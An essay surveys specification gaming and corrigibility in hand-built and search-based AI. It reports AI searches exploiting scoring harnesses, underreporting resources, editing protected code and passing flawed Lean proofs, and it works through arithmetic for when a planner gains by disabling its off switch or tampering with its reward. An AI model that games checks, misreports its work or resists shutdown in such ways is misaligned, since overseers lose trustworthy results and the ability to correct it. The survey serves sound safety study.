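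In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave a hand-built prover, LEO-II, the axioms from the logician Kurt Gödel's manuscript argument for the existence of God. LEO-II derived a contradiction from them. Gödel's definition allowed a property to count as a thing's essence even if the thing didn't have that property. A property that nothing can have, such as being different from itself, therefore counted as an essence of everything, while the other axioms implied that something must have it. Because the axioms were contradictory, the prover could have used them to prove either that God exists or that God doesn't. The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument requires a thing to have the property that is its essence, and it is consistent.

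The fault did no harm here because the researchers were looking for it. They could not have detected it from a prover whose only output was "theorem proved".

### Language models that write programs for a fixed checker

GenProg could only rearrange code that already existed. In many recent systems, a language model writes the changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model to improve some of the better ones, runs the results through a scoring program, and adds the best to the collection. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), one of several mathematical papers that use AlphaEvolve, calls the scoring program the harness and keeps it fixed, while the search changes only a marked section of code.

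The language model is a trained network whose contents nobody wrote, but the harness and the loop around it are ordinary code. The model gets no training on the problem, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so the search doesn't teach it a new objective. The programs it writes are readable. If such a system exploits its score, the flaw it uses is in the code that people wrote.

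Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. The paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in how the researchers had set up a problem.

AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring program most clearly on the first problem it was tried on, which was to find a function that made a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio could not exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up suggesting a highly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and the score impossibly high.

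As a simplified example, suppose a program estimates the integral of a function from 0 to 1 by averaging the function's values at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an integral of 0, but the program's estimate will be 1. No ordinary function would have this shape, and a person testing the program on ordinary functions would find it accurate.

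Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, for which a simple sum gives the exact integral. This restricts the candidates instead of improving the estimate. With similar restrictions, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds for several related problems without cheating.

Another remedy is to let the search use approximate arithmetic and then check the best solution exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for a bound on how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. The researchers rounded the numbers in AlphaEvolve's solution to exact fractions, recalculated everything from those, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction that erred on the safe side. Rounding errors might still make the search less efficient, but they can't carry over into the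 published bound.

Mathematical objectives are relatively easy to specify, because people can often state exactly what counts as a solution. Even so, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve typically began with a clear objective and then spent many months working out which constraints they had left unstated.

*Vulcan* (2025) describes using a language model to search for better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory that discards old items to make room for new ones. Each rule had to report how much extra memory it used per item, and the model wrote rules that consistently underreported this memory. After fifty rounds, the best rules appeared to beat the simplest method, discarding the oldest item first, by 3% to 5.1%, but part of this gain came from the false reports. Some rules with memory bugs also passed the evaluation. As with Eurisko's lists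 of discoverers, the evaluation relied on what a component reported about itself.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that choose which entries to keep, within a fixed budget, in a language model's cache, which is its record of the text it has read so far. The harness did not check the length of the list each program returned. The search found a program that effectively did nothing, apparently leaving the model with more entries than the budget allowed. When the researchers added the length check and corrected two of the evolved programs, one scored 68.2 and the other only 27.0.

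The same project produced a second exploit, which changed code that the search was supposed to leave alone. The language model had been told to suggest improvements to the program, but not about the markers around the part it was allowed to edit. The researchers discarded the result and reported an earlier program.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to speed up research on computer systems, observed that reward hacking became more frequent and more subtle when the model could replace a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. It recommends removing from the file any code that doesn't need to evolve. Lenat eventually took the same measure with Eurisko, putting some of its code beyond the reach of its rules.

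Each of these exploits was a few lines of ordinary code, and a person who read the right lines could see what was wrong. But the harness only ran the code, so the search had already selected the program by then. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system, Vesper, in which a second AI agent inspects the code of each candidate that passes and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper excludes suspected exploits from the pool of parents, so that one false high score doesn't spread through the population, as happened in GenProg after the answer file was deleted. The second agent is itself a language model, and a search might eventually find code that misleads it.

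### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Formal proof ought to be the hardest case to exploit, because in Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. Unlike AlphaEvolve's model, it was trained by reinforcement learning on whether its proofs passed the checker. The written objective therefore shaped the model itself, and the model could learn to exploit the checker.

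Soon after the release of DeepSeek-Prover V2, InfoQ (2025) reported concerns from Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, about misstated problems and hidden gaps in the proofs. Lean users traced some of the gaps to a bug in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, which Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. Lean's "apply?" command looks for a known result that would finish the proof. If it fails, it leaves a placeholder called "sorry", and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. But when a proof combined this command with a certain type mismatch, the bug kept Lean from reporting the placeholder. At least three of the model's proofs passed this way.

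Rute and Baksys (2025) discuss another suspect proof, of a problem from the Putnam competition for university students. A mathematician would immediately reject it because its intermediate steps are several variations of the answer, all unproved, and its conclusion relies on the last of them.

The bug was in the software around the kernel, and a newer version or an independent check could remove it. A wrongly stated theorem is harder to deal with because the kernel can be working perfectly. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss the problem mathd_algebra_275 from miniF2F, a standard collection of test problems in Lean. In English, the problem is to find the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 6x + 2, given that the same root raised to the power 3x − 3 equals 1/5. The answer is 121/25.

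The mistake appears to lie in how the Lean version writes the fourth root, as 11 to the power 1/4. Unless someone specifies otherwise, Lean treats the 1 and the 4 in such an exponent as whole numbers, and in whole-number division 1/4 is 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, the given equation becomes

1 = 1/5

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem with the command "exfalso", which replaces the conclusion with "false" as the statement to prove from what is given. The proof succeeded because the given equation was false. The same proof would have worked if the problem had given the answer as 7.

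It is unclear whether the model had learned to look for such mistakes. One suggestion in the discussion was that it had picked up the habit in training, where many problems may have contained similar errors. Another prover, Kimina, had not solved the problem, and neither team had noticed that the problem was flawed. The proof was quite readable, and the word "exfalso" was a clue, but not a decisive one, since valid proofs by contradiction use the same step.

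*ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean proofs, distinguishes three ways such a result can mislead. The proof may have a gap, the formal statement may differ from the intended one, or the problem may be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other. A program can do much of the checking for gaps and contradictory assumptions. It can list every axiom a proof depends on, which exposes a hidden "sorry", and try to derive "false" from the assumptions, much as Beer's team replaced part of a formula with "false".

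Checking whether a consistent statement is the intended one is a separate problem, because the intended one exists only in English or in somebody's head. *ProofGate* uses an estimated alignment score for this check, so the last check on a formal proof is again an approximate measure that a search could exploit. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would require a proof that a system meets a safety specification. They depend on the same comparison, but with a much longer statement to get right.

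## Whether an agent with a written goal would tamper with its score or resist correction

A planner could be built to pursue only an exactly defined goal, such as winning at chess, with no training that could change it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even such a planner could be dangerous. Unless its designers were very careful, he wrote, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

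### Omohundro's argument and its premises

The robot chooses the actions that it predicts will win the most games. It can't win while it is off, so it rates plans that lead to shutdown very low. It would also win fewer games if someone gave it a different goal, so it protects the goal it has. More computers and electricity would help it win, so it acquires them. Nobody wrote these aims into the code. They are instrumental goals, which a planner pursues because they help it achieve another goal. Omohundro called them drives.

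Omohundro meant the argument to cover hand-built AI. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he included theorem provers and if-then rule systems alongside neural networks. He allowed exceptions, saying a planner might change its goal if the goal was about its own goal, if storing the goal took up too much memory, or if a visible commitment to retaliate would deter an attacker. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he also said that a careful choice of goal could counteract the drives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called his arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical.

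The conclusion needs three premises. The planner has to judge every plan, including plans to change its goal, by the goal it has now. Its model of the world has to be accurate and include the planner itself, its off switch and the people who use it. And its actions have to be able to reach this machinery. The older programs met some of these conditions but not all of them:

| System | Fixed goal | Model that includes itself and its operators | Actions that reach its own machinery |
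|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | No, only the board | No, only legal moves |
| GenProg | Yes, the tests | No | Partly, since candidates could delete files |
| Eurisko | No, it could change its own criteria | No | Yes |
| Omohundro's robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary chess program could search for ever without finding a plan to disable its off switch, because its model contains no switch.

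Eurisko had access to its own code but did not protect its goal. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* quotes Lenat recalling that he would leave the program running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its criteria so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. The kind of planner Omohundro describes would have judged this change by the old criteria and rejected it, because doing nothing would produce no discoveries.

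### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose a planner gets 100 points for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. There is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. It could disable the switch, but this would take time and cost 5 points. Its expected scores are

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 100 = 90  
disable the switch: 100 − 5 = 95

so it disables the switch. It doesn't need to fear shutdown or dislike its operators, and the goal doesn't have to mention the switch.

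Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved a general version in *Corrigibility* (2015). For any action that makes shutdown less likely but otherwise lowers the planner's score, the planner will prefer that action if the score it assigns to shutting down is low enough.

The planner leaves the switch alone if the chance of shutdown is below 5%, or if disabling the switch deducts more than 10 points. If the operators had a 5% chance of catching the attempt and stopping the planner, disabling the switch would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90, the same as leaving it alone. But disabling it unnoticed would still be worth up to 95, so supervision gives the planner a reason to look for a way to do that.

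The engineers could subtract 50 points for disabling the switch. Soares and colleagues doubted that such penalties would work, and compared them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A penalty applies only to the actions its definition covers, so the planner could still gain by persuading the operators not to press the switch, or by building a second machine without a switch. Dantzig's limits on single foods had failed in the same way.

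### Falsified inputs

A planner might also raise its score directly. Omohundro's robot would probably keep count of its wins in a memory register. If its written goal were to make the number in the register as large as possible, the easiest plan would be to increase the number without playing. People call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat. A robot whose goal was to win games would have no reason to edit the register, because it would predict that doing so wouldn't win any.

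Omohundro cited Eurisko in this part of his paper as an example of what he called counterfeit utility. In his version, which Yampolskiy quotes, H59 is a "parasite" that takes credit for highly rated rules, whereas Lenat wrote that it took credit for conjectures. Omohundro expected that a capable AI that could plan and understood itself would work hard to keep such parasites out, because they would make it worse at achieving its goal. H59 had reached the top of Eurisko's ratings without any planning.

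In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving agents a "delusion box", a device that replaces an agent's observations of the world with any others it chooses. One of their agents receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its written goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They called it a reinforcement-learning agent, but it is an ideal planner and not a trained network, so it has no learned objective.

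Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their reasoning. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it could earn honestly in a world with the box. The expected average rewards are

use the box: at least P  
don't use it: at most rP + (1 − P)

The second line generously assigns a perfect reward to any world without the box. Even so, if r is 0.6, using the box is better once P is above about 71%. An agent in a world with a box can explore until it is practically certain that the box exists, and then use it. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent seeking a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, as would an agent trying to predict its next observation, but that an agent seeking only knowledge would not use it consistently. Hibbard points out that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

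*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that tampers with its reward would be dangerous because it is maximizing all the reward it expects in the future. Its best plan would therefore include stopping people from turning off its computer or undoing the tampering.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Hibbard's solution was to define the agent's goal in terms of a model of the world. The agent builds this model from its actions and observations, then calculates its score from the model's state. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and watching a film does not satisfy that concern because it can change what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

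He tested this on a small imaginary world with three hidden variables, each true or false. They follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace what it sees with any values.

The agent chooses the likelier value, so its expected score is the larger of

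P(third variable is true) and P(third variable is false)

To keep this close to 1, the agent needs to see the other two variables. If it falsified its observations, it would miss the occasional random changes, and its guesses would eventually be no better than chance. Hibbard proved that this agent would not use its delusion box.

Hibbard acknowledges limits to this result. He showed it only for simple examples, not for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and their description might match nothing in the model or more than one thing. If the world were completely predictable, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe the world and would have no reason to avoid the box.

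In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish falsifying the inputs to a score from changing the program that calculates it. Hibbard's approach deals with falsified inputs. For changes to the program, they analyse an older idea called current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent rates all its plans with the program it has now.

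Their running example is an agent that gets a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses a point for each rock. Suppose one plan delivers two diamonds, and another delivers nothing and instead edits the program that computes the score so that it reports 1,000. An agent that maximizes whatever score the program will report chooses the edit. An agent that evaluates both plans with the current program rates them at 2 and 0, so it delivers the diamonds.

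Everitt and colleagues find out which designs remove an incentive by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decisions through the event to its reward, the agent has no such goal, however capable it is. The presence of a chain doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. The guarantee also depends on the diagram being right, and it doesn't cover any real route from the agent to its score that the designers leave out.

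These designs would not have stopped most of the failures in the last two sections. Everitt and colleagues exclude cases in which an agent exploits a bad score without interfering with it, as a planner would if it recommended gallons of vinegar but left its scoring program alone. They also consider only outer alignment.

Rating plans with the current program stops the agent from corrupting its own score, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop people from correcting that program. Suppose the operators realize that they wanted rocks after all and plan to change the program. The agent expects that after the change it will deliver two rocks, which the current program scores at −2. If it blocks the change and delivers two diamonds, it scores 2. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such updates as a form of reward tampering.

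### Compensation for shutdown

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They studied the simplest case, a shutdown button, and set five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the press. Any machines it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

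Engineers could give the planner points for shutting down, but the number has to be right. In the switch example, if shutting down is worth s points, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 + 0.1s. This equals the 95 points for disabling the switch when s is 50. If the planner can also get itself switched off by giving up 5 points, it will do so once s is above about 106. Any value between 50 and about 106 is therefore safe. If both kinds of interference lose only 1 point, the safe range shrinks to between 90 and about 101. A cleverer planner would presumably find ways to interfere that lose fewer points, so the engineers would have to set the value more precisely. Setting it too high could be dangerous, because a planner that couldn't reach its own switch might do harm until somebody pressed it.

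Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. An ordinary planner would try to get control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to do either.

Soares and colleagues worked out a version that recalculates the compensation for every action. If U is the planner's normal score and S its score for shutting down, the compensation for an action a is

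f(a) = E[U | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

If someone presses the switch, the planner receives S plus the compensation, f(a). In the example, S is 0 and f(a) is 100 if the planner leaves the switch alone, so it gets 100 points whether or not it is switched off. It has no reason to disable the switch, because doing so is still worth only 95. It will also shut down when told to, because the compensation doesn't depend on what it does after the switch is pressed.

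This meets the first condition, but Soares and colleagues showed that it fails others. An indifferent planner won't give up any points to keep its shutdown switch working. For example, a planner writing software for heavy construction machines won't make them obey the shutdown command if doing so would lower its score by even a hundredth of a point. This holds however much damage the machines would cause after a shutdown, because f adds back the points the planner would lose from the damage.

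In the second failure, the planner arranges for its own switch to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the unpressed case would be worth 10. Because the compensation makes the pressed case worth the same, the planner calculates an expected score of 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands.

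Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the second failure. They considered the first harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself. They were also unsure what "shut down" means. For example, a planner halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its machines.

### Uncertainty about the goal

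In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent knows its goal. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to its action being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance to its being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 7 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision is useful information.

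If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot is confident to degree p (at least one half) that its action is good, the advantage of waiting over acting is

Δ = 10(1 − p − e)

The robot waits only if it thinks the human makes mistakes less often than it does. If it is 70% confident, it tolerates a human who is wrong up to 30% of the time, but at 99% confidence it tolerates an error rate of only 1%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let the human switch it off. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a later extension by Garber and colleagues, in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist.

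*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the approach also requires the robot to be trying already to maximize the human's utility, a goal nobody knows how to write down. A planner with an exact goal, such as winning at chess, has nothing to learn from the human about that goal, so in deciding whether to accept correction it would consider only the games it might lose by doing so.

An agent may still resist correction if it is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and ask people, but it would still resist if they tried to stop it from drugging them.

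### Later proposals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considered situations where an agent can either shut down and get no further reward, or tamper with its reward and fix all later rewards at more than twice the normal maximum. Nayebi proved that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every such situation.

Nayebi proposes giving the agent several separate values in a strict order. The agent compares plans on the most important value and considers the next one only if they tie. If keeping the switch working came before finishing the task, the planner in the switch example would choose between its plans without comparing 90 with 95. This method doesn't require uncertainty about the goal. But Soares and colleagues had already warned against giving shutdown absolute priority, since an agent might use huge amounts of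 resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. Somebody would also have to define "keeping the switch working" well enough that a planner searching for exceptions wouldn't find any.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley regards shutdown as more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one. He has proposed an agent that *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes as neutral between shorter and longer runs. In a simple version, the agent compares plans only for runs of the same length. If the planner in the example runs to the end, it scores 100 for leaving the switch alone and 95 for trying to disable it. If it is switched off early, the scores are 0 and −5. Leaving the switch alone is better in both cases, so the chance of shutdown doesn't affect its choice.

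Omohundro's argument raises a doubt about this. He thought self-improving systems would turn themselves into ordinary maximizers, because any other pattern of choices could waste resources. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. A missing preference between two options need not cause a loss like that, so a system may have less reason to add one.

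*Corrigibility Transformation* presents a construction that it says works for any goal and meets four of the five conditions, with an extension to cover machines the agent builds. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead narrows the task by requiring an agent to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

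### Nobody has built this agent by hand

A defender of hand-built AI can reply that all these results concern a hypothetical machine. Eurisko could simulate space battles, but it had no model of Lenat and could not predict that he might switch it off. Its rules damaged its own code by trial and error. Omohundro said in 2007 that no self-improving system with a formal model of itself existed yet, although he knew of at least five groups working on one. Soares and colleagues agreed that it is easy to make a simple program shut down. The problem they describe arises only for an agent that can consider ways to prevent the shutdown.

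This reply seems right for the programs that people built by hand. Their records give no reason to think that any of them protected its goal or its power supply. The reply is a weaker defence of hand-building as a method, because these programs were safe only in that they lacked information about the off switch. Their written goals would not have stopped them from interfering with the switch if they had had that information and been able to reach it.

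The AI systems with the most knowledge of operators and off switches are now trained ones. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that some of them have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They are poor evidence about agents with written goals, because training shaped what they pursue. However, engineers could combine a written goal and a hand-coded planner with a learned model of the world, as in Hibbard's agent. Training would not change that agent's goal, but it could supply the knowledge of operators and off switches that Eurisko lacked.

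## Whether a self-serving rule counts as inner misalignment

If a hand-built planner ever did resist shutdown, it would be pursuing a goal that somebody had written into it. Defenders of hand-built AI can accept this and still argue that such systems escape one kind of failure completely. Their argument has two premises:

1. Inner misalignment requires a goal that nobody wrote.
2. A hand-built system contains only goals that people wrote.

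Therefore a hand-built system can't be inner misaligned. The vinegar in Dantzig's diet doesn't contradict this, because it came from an outer gap between what he wanted and what he wrote. H59 is a harder case because Eurisko generated that rule itself, and nobody had asked for a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries.

### When people wrote both goals

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since Hubinger and colleagues say that programmers do not directly specify a mesa-objective. But the objective used to select a system can also differ from the goal the system pursues when both are written down.

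Suppose a delivery company tests ten hand-written route planners, each with a different goal, on flat city streets and keeps the one whose vans arrive soonest. The winner minimizes distance, because the shortest route on those streets is also the fastest. In the mountains, it sends vans up steep tracks even when a longer road would be faster. The company selected for speed but got a planner that minimizes distance, much as training an agent in mazes with red doors can produce one that pursues red things.

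A defender can say that this doesn't count, because a programmer wrote the planner's goal. This reply saves the premise and concedes little, since anyone can inspect the winning planner and see that it minimizes distance. The argument then depends on the second premise.

### Eurisko as a learning program

Lenat subtitled his 1983 paper "A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts". In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were new heuristics that Lenat thought valuable. For example, the program had found that multiplying numbers was quick but finding all the ways to factor one was slow. Without anyone typing it in, Eurisko produced the rule that if it was going to use an inverse function even once, it should usually look for a fast way to compute that function.

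Eurisko also learned in the modern sense. Hubinger and colleagues mention genetic algorithms alongside gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, as methods that improve a system by small steps. Eurisko similarly varied its rules and kept the ones that rated well, although its heuristics guided many of the changes and Lenat weeded the results by hand. People wrote its first rules, its language and its rating scheme, and the program produced many of the later rules. So Eurisko is hand-built in the sense that it had no neural network, even though some of its parts were learned.

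A learned rule isn't necessarily a learned goal, however. In the wargame, Eurisko noticed that ships with energy guns kept losing and concluded that a weapon that can't hit at all at one range is probably not worth having in quantity. Energy guns couldn't fire at long range, but the ships lost because the guns couldn't get through heavy armour. Lenat thought the rule was a good one anyway, though the program had reached it by mistake. A short-range weapon that pierced armour would have exposed the error. Like the agent in the maze, the program had relied on a feature that happened to accompany the one that mattered. But its error was a false belief about weapons, which it still used to try to win battles.

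### Whether H59 had a goal

To count as an optimizer, H59 would have had to run a search, and nothing in Lenat's description suggests that it did. It added its name without comparing ways of getting credit. If Lenat had moved the list of discoverers to another slot, H59 would presumably have kept writing in the old one. So H59 was not a mesa-optimizer and had no mesa-objective, even though a search had produced it.

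Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. H59's behavioural objective would be getting its name onto lists. But they point out that even a brick has a behavioural objective, so having one shows very little.

Eurisko could in principle have produced a rule that ran its own search. Lenat had included general methods as ordinary rules in the program, such as hill climbing, which repeatedly makes whatever small change improves a score. If Eurisko had changed the score that such a rule tried to improve, it would have created a small optimizer with a goal nobody wrote. Lenat doesn't report this happening, and he says the general methods seldom produced anything useful and had fairly low Worths, because a specific heuristic usually did the job faster.

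H59 therefore doesn't refute the second premise, but it shows that Eurisko could promote a rule that had no goal and still worked against the program's purpose. People who worry about inner misalignment would presumably want a name for that too.

### Outer or inner?

One can argue that H59 was an outer failure because the score Eurisko selected for did not capture what Lenat wanted. Eurisko favoured rules with a high Worth, and Worth depended on a list that the rules could edit. H59 was an excellent rule by that score, as the program computed it. Lenat's eventual repair fits this diagnosis, because he protected some of the program's code and did not try to stop the program from generating rules like H59.

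On the other hand, the scoring of the conjectures seems to have been sound. H59 added its name only to conjectures that already had a high Worth, so someone who judged Eurisko by its conjectures would have noticed nothing wrong. Most rules listed as a conjecture's discoverers had in fact discovered it, but the program promoted H59 for being listed, which resembles the maze with red doors.

In the maze, the score was correct, but training still could not distinguish the two agents because every door was red. In Eurisko, by contrast, a correct count of discoveries would have given H59 no credit from the start, so H59 was an outer alignment failure in terms of how Eurisko selected its rules.

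The comparison with inner misalignment still partly applies to the program as a whole. Eurisko rated its conjectures and used credit assignment to turn those ratings into ratings for its rules. H59 exploited that conversion, so one part of the program gained influence for reasons unrelated to the program's success. If Lenat had secured the list but left the existing ratings alone, H59 would have kept its rating of 999 and the influence that came with it.

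### Kickbacks

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) described Eurisko as an ecosystem of heuristics in which rules like H59 were parasites. They borrowed the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy from evolutionary biology, meaning one that no rival can displace once most of the population follows it. They argued that the stable strategy in a market is to produce useful things and be wary of fraud, while in Eurisko it was self-reward.

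They doubted that protecting part of the code would solve this. Protection would work only if it covered every rule that assigned value, and then the program could no longer improve its own judgement, which was much of the point of Eurisko.

Forbidding rules to reward themselves wouldn't be enough either. Suppose rule J often gives rule H a high rating. If H happens to do something that raises J's rating, J gets more computing time and so gives H high ratings more often. Neither rule credits itself, so the ban would not catch them. Miller and Drexler called a boost like the one H gives J a kickback. They predicted that such arrangements would arise spontaneously, but they did not report seeing one, and they presented many of their points as hypotheses to test.

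### Parasites in Holland's classifier systems

John Holland, who pioneered genetic algorithms, had met a similar problem in his classifier systems. A classifier system is a population of if-then rules, each with a strength, that communicate through a shared message board. When messages match a rule's "if" part, the rule bids a share of its strength for the right to post its own message. Some messages make the system act. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies strong rules with changes and discards weak ones.

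Rewards often arrive only at the end of a long series of actions, so Holland needed a way to credit the rules that had acted earlier. In his method, the bucket brigade, each winning rule transfers its bid to the rules whose messages it responded to, and credit passes back along the chain.

Suppose that rule A turns a robot towards a door, B moves it there, and C opens the door, which earns 50 points. Each rule bids a tenth of its strength. C receives 50 points each time and gives its bid to B, so C's strength settles at 500, where its bid is also 50. B then receives 50 points from C each time and also settles at 500, as does A, although only C receives the reward directly.

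Another rule, D, could respond to the same message as C but do nothing useful. Several rules can be active at once in a classifier system, and the active rules usually share the reward. C and D then get 25 points each, and the strength of both settles at 250, so the genetic algorithm is as likely to copy D as C. With nine rules like D, the reward splits ten ways and C's strength falls to 50, which may be low enough for the system to discard C and leave no rule that opens the door.

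A rule can gain credit even if it does harm. If D jammed the door half the time, it would still average 12.5 points per attempt, compared with zero if it stayed out. D only has to be active when the reward arrives, whereas H59 had to change a record to gain credit.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, traced this to a lack of property rights, meaning that no rule has a clear claim to the reward. They wrote that classifier systems had rarely maintained stable chains of more than a few rules. They were promoting a rival system, but they cited earlier work by Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg for this claim.

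### Baum's economy of programs

Miller and Drexler had suggested that programs like Eurisko use money. A rule would have to pay for computing time and help from other rules, and no rule could create money. Two rules that only rewarded each other would run out, because their payments to each other would add nothing to their combined money while they kept paying for computing time.

Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, described a system of this kind, which he named Hayek after the economist. The version he later developed with Igor Durdanovic contains hundreds or thousands of small programs, each with a sum of money. They solve a puzzle by taking turns to own it:

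1. Each program simulates its own moves on the puzzle and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, makes its moves, and collects any reward the puzzle gives.
3. The programs hold another auction, and the next winner pays the current owner.

A program with enough money creates an altered copy of itself, gives it some starting capital and takes a share of the copy's profits, usually a tenth. Programs also pay a tiny tax for each instruction they run, and the system deletes any program whose money falls below its starting capital.

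Before taxes and the shares paid to creators, each owner's profit is what it receives minus what it paid. If the bids in a run are b₁, b₂, … bₙ and the puzzle gives a reward R at the end, the profits add up to

(b₂ − b₁) + (b₃ − b₂) + … + (R − bₙ) = R − b₁

Every payment between programs cancels out, so together they can gain only what the puzzle pays. Baum and Durdanovic give the bids for one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a small grid to let one of them out:

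| Program | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| a1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| a1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| a1198 | 13.741 | 13.000 | −0.741 |

The total profit is 6.251, the reward of 13 minus the first bid. The last program also won the final auction, with a bid of 13.853 that it paid to itself. It had slightly overestimated the value of its position and lost money on this puzzle, though it was making a profit on others.

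A program like H59 would do badly here because there is no list of contributors to add its name to. To receive money, a program has to outbid the others for the puzzle and then sell it on. If it leaves the puzzle unchanged, the next buyer has no reason to pay extra.

### How well the economy worked

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek mainly on a puzzle with coloured blocks. Hayek had to copy one stack of blocks by moving other blocks one at a time among three stacks, and it earned a reward only if the copy was correct when it announced that it had finished. The programs started as random code. In the best run, they solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks, with hundreds of programs acting in sequence. A few removed misplaced blocks, about a thousand specialized in adding correct ones, and others announced that the job was done.

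This run used a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, Hayek solved stacks of about 50 blocks. On an easier version of the puzzle, a neural network that Baum and Durdanovic trained for comparison solved stacks of about eight blocks with the function and four without it. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube before it stopped improving. Over several runs, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles sold with Rush Hour.

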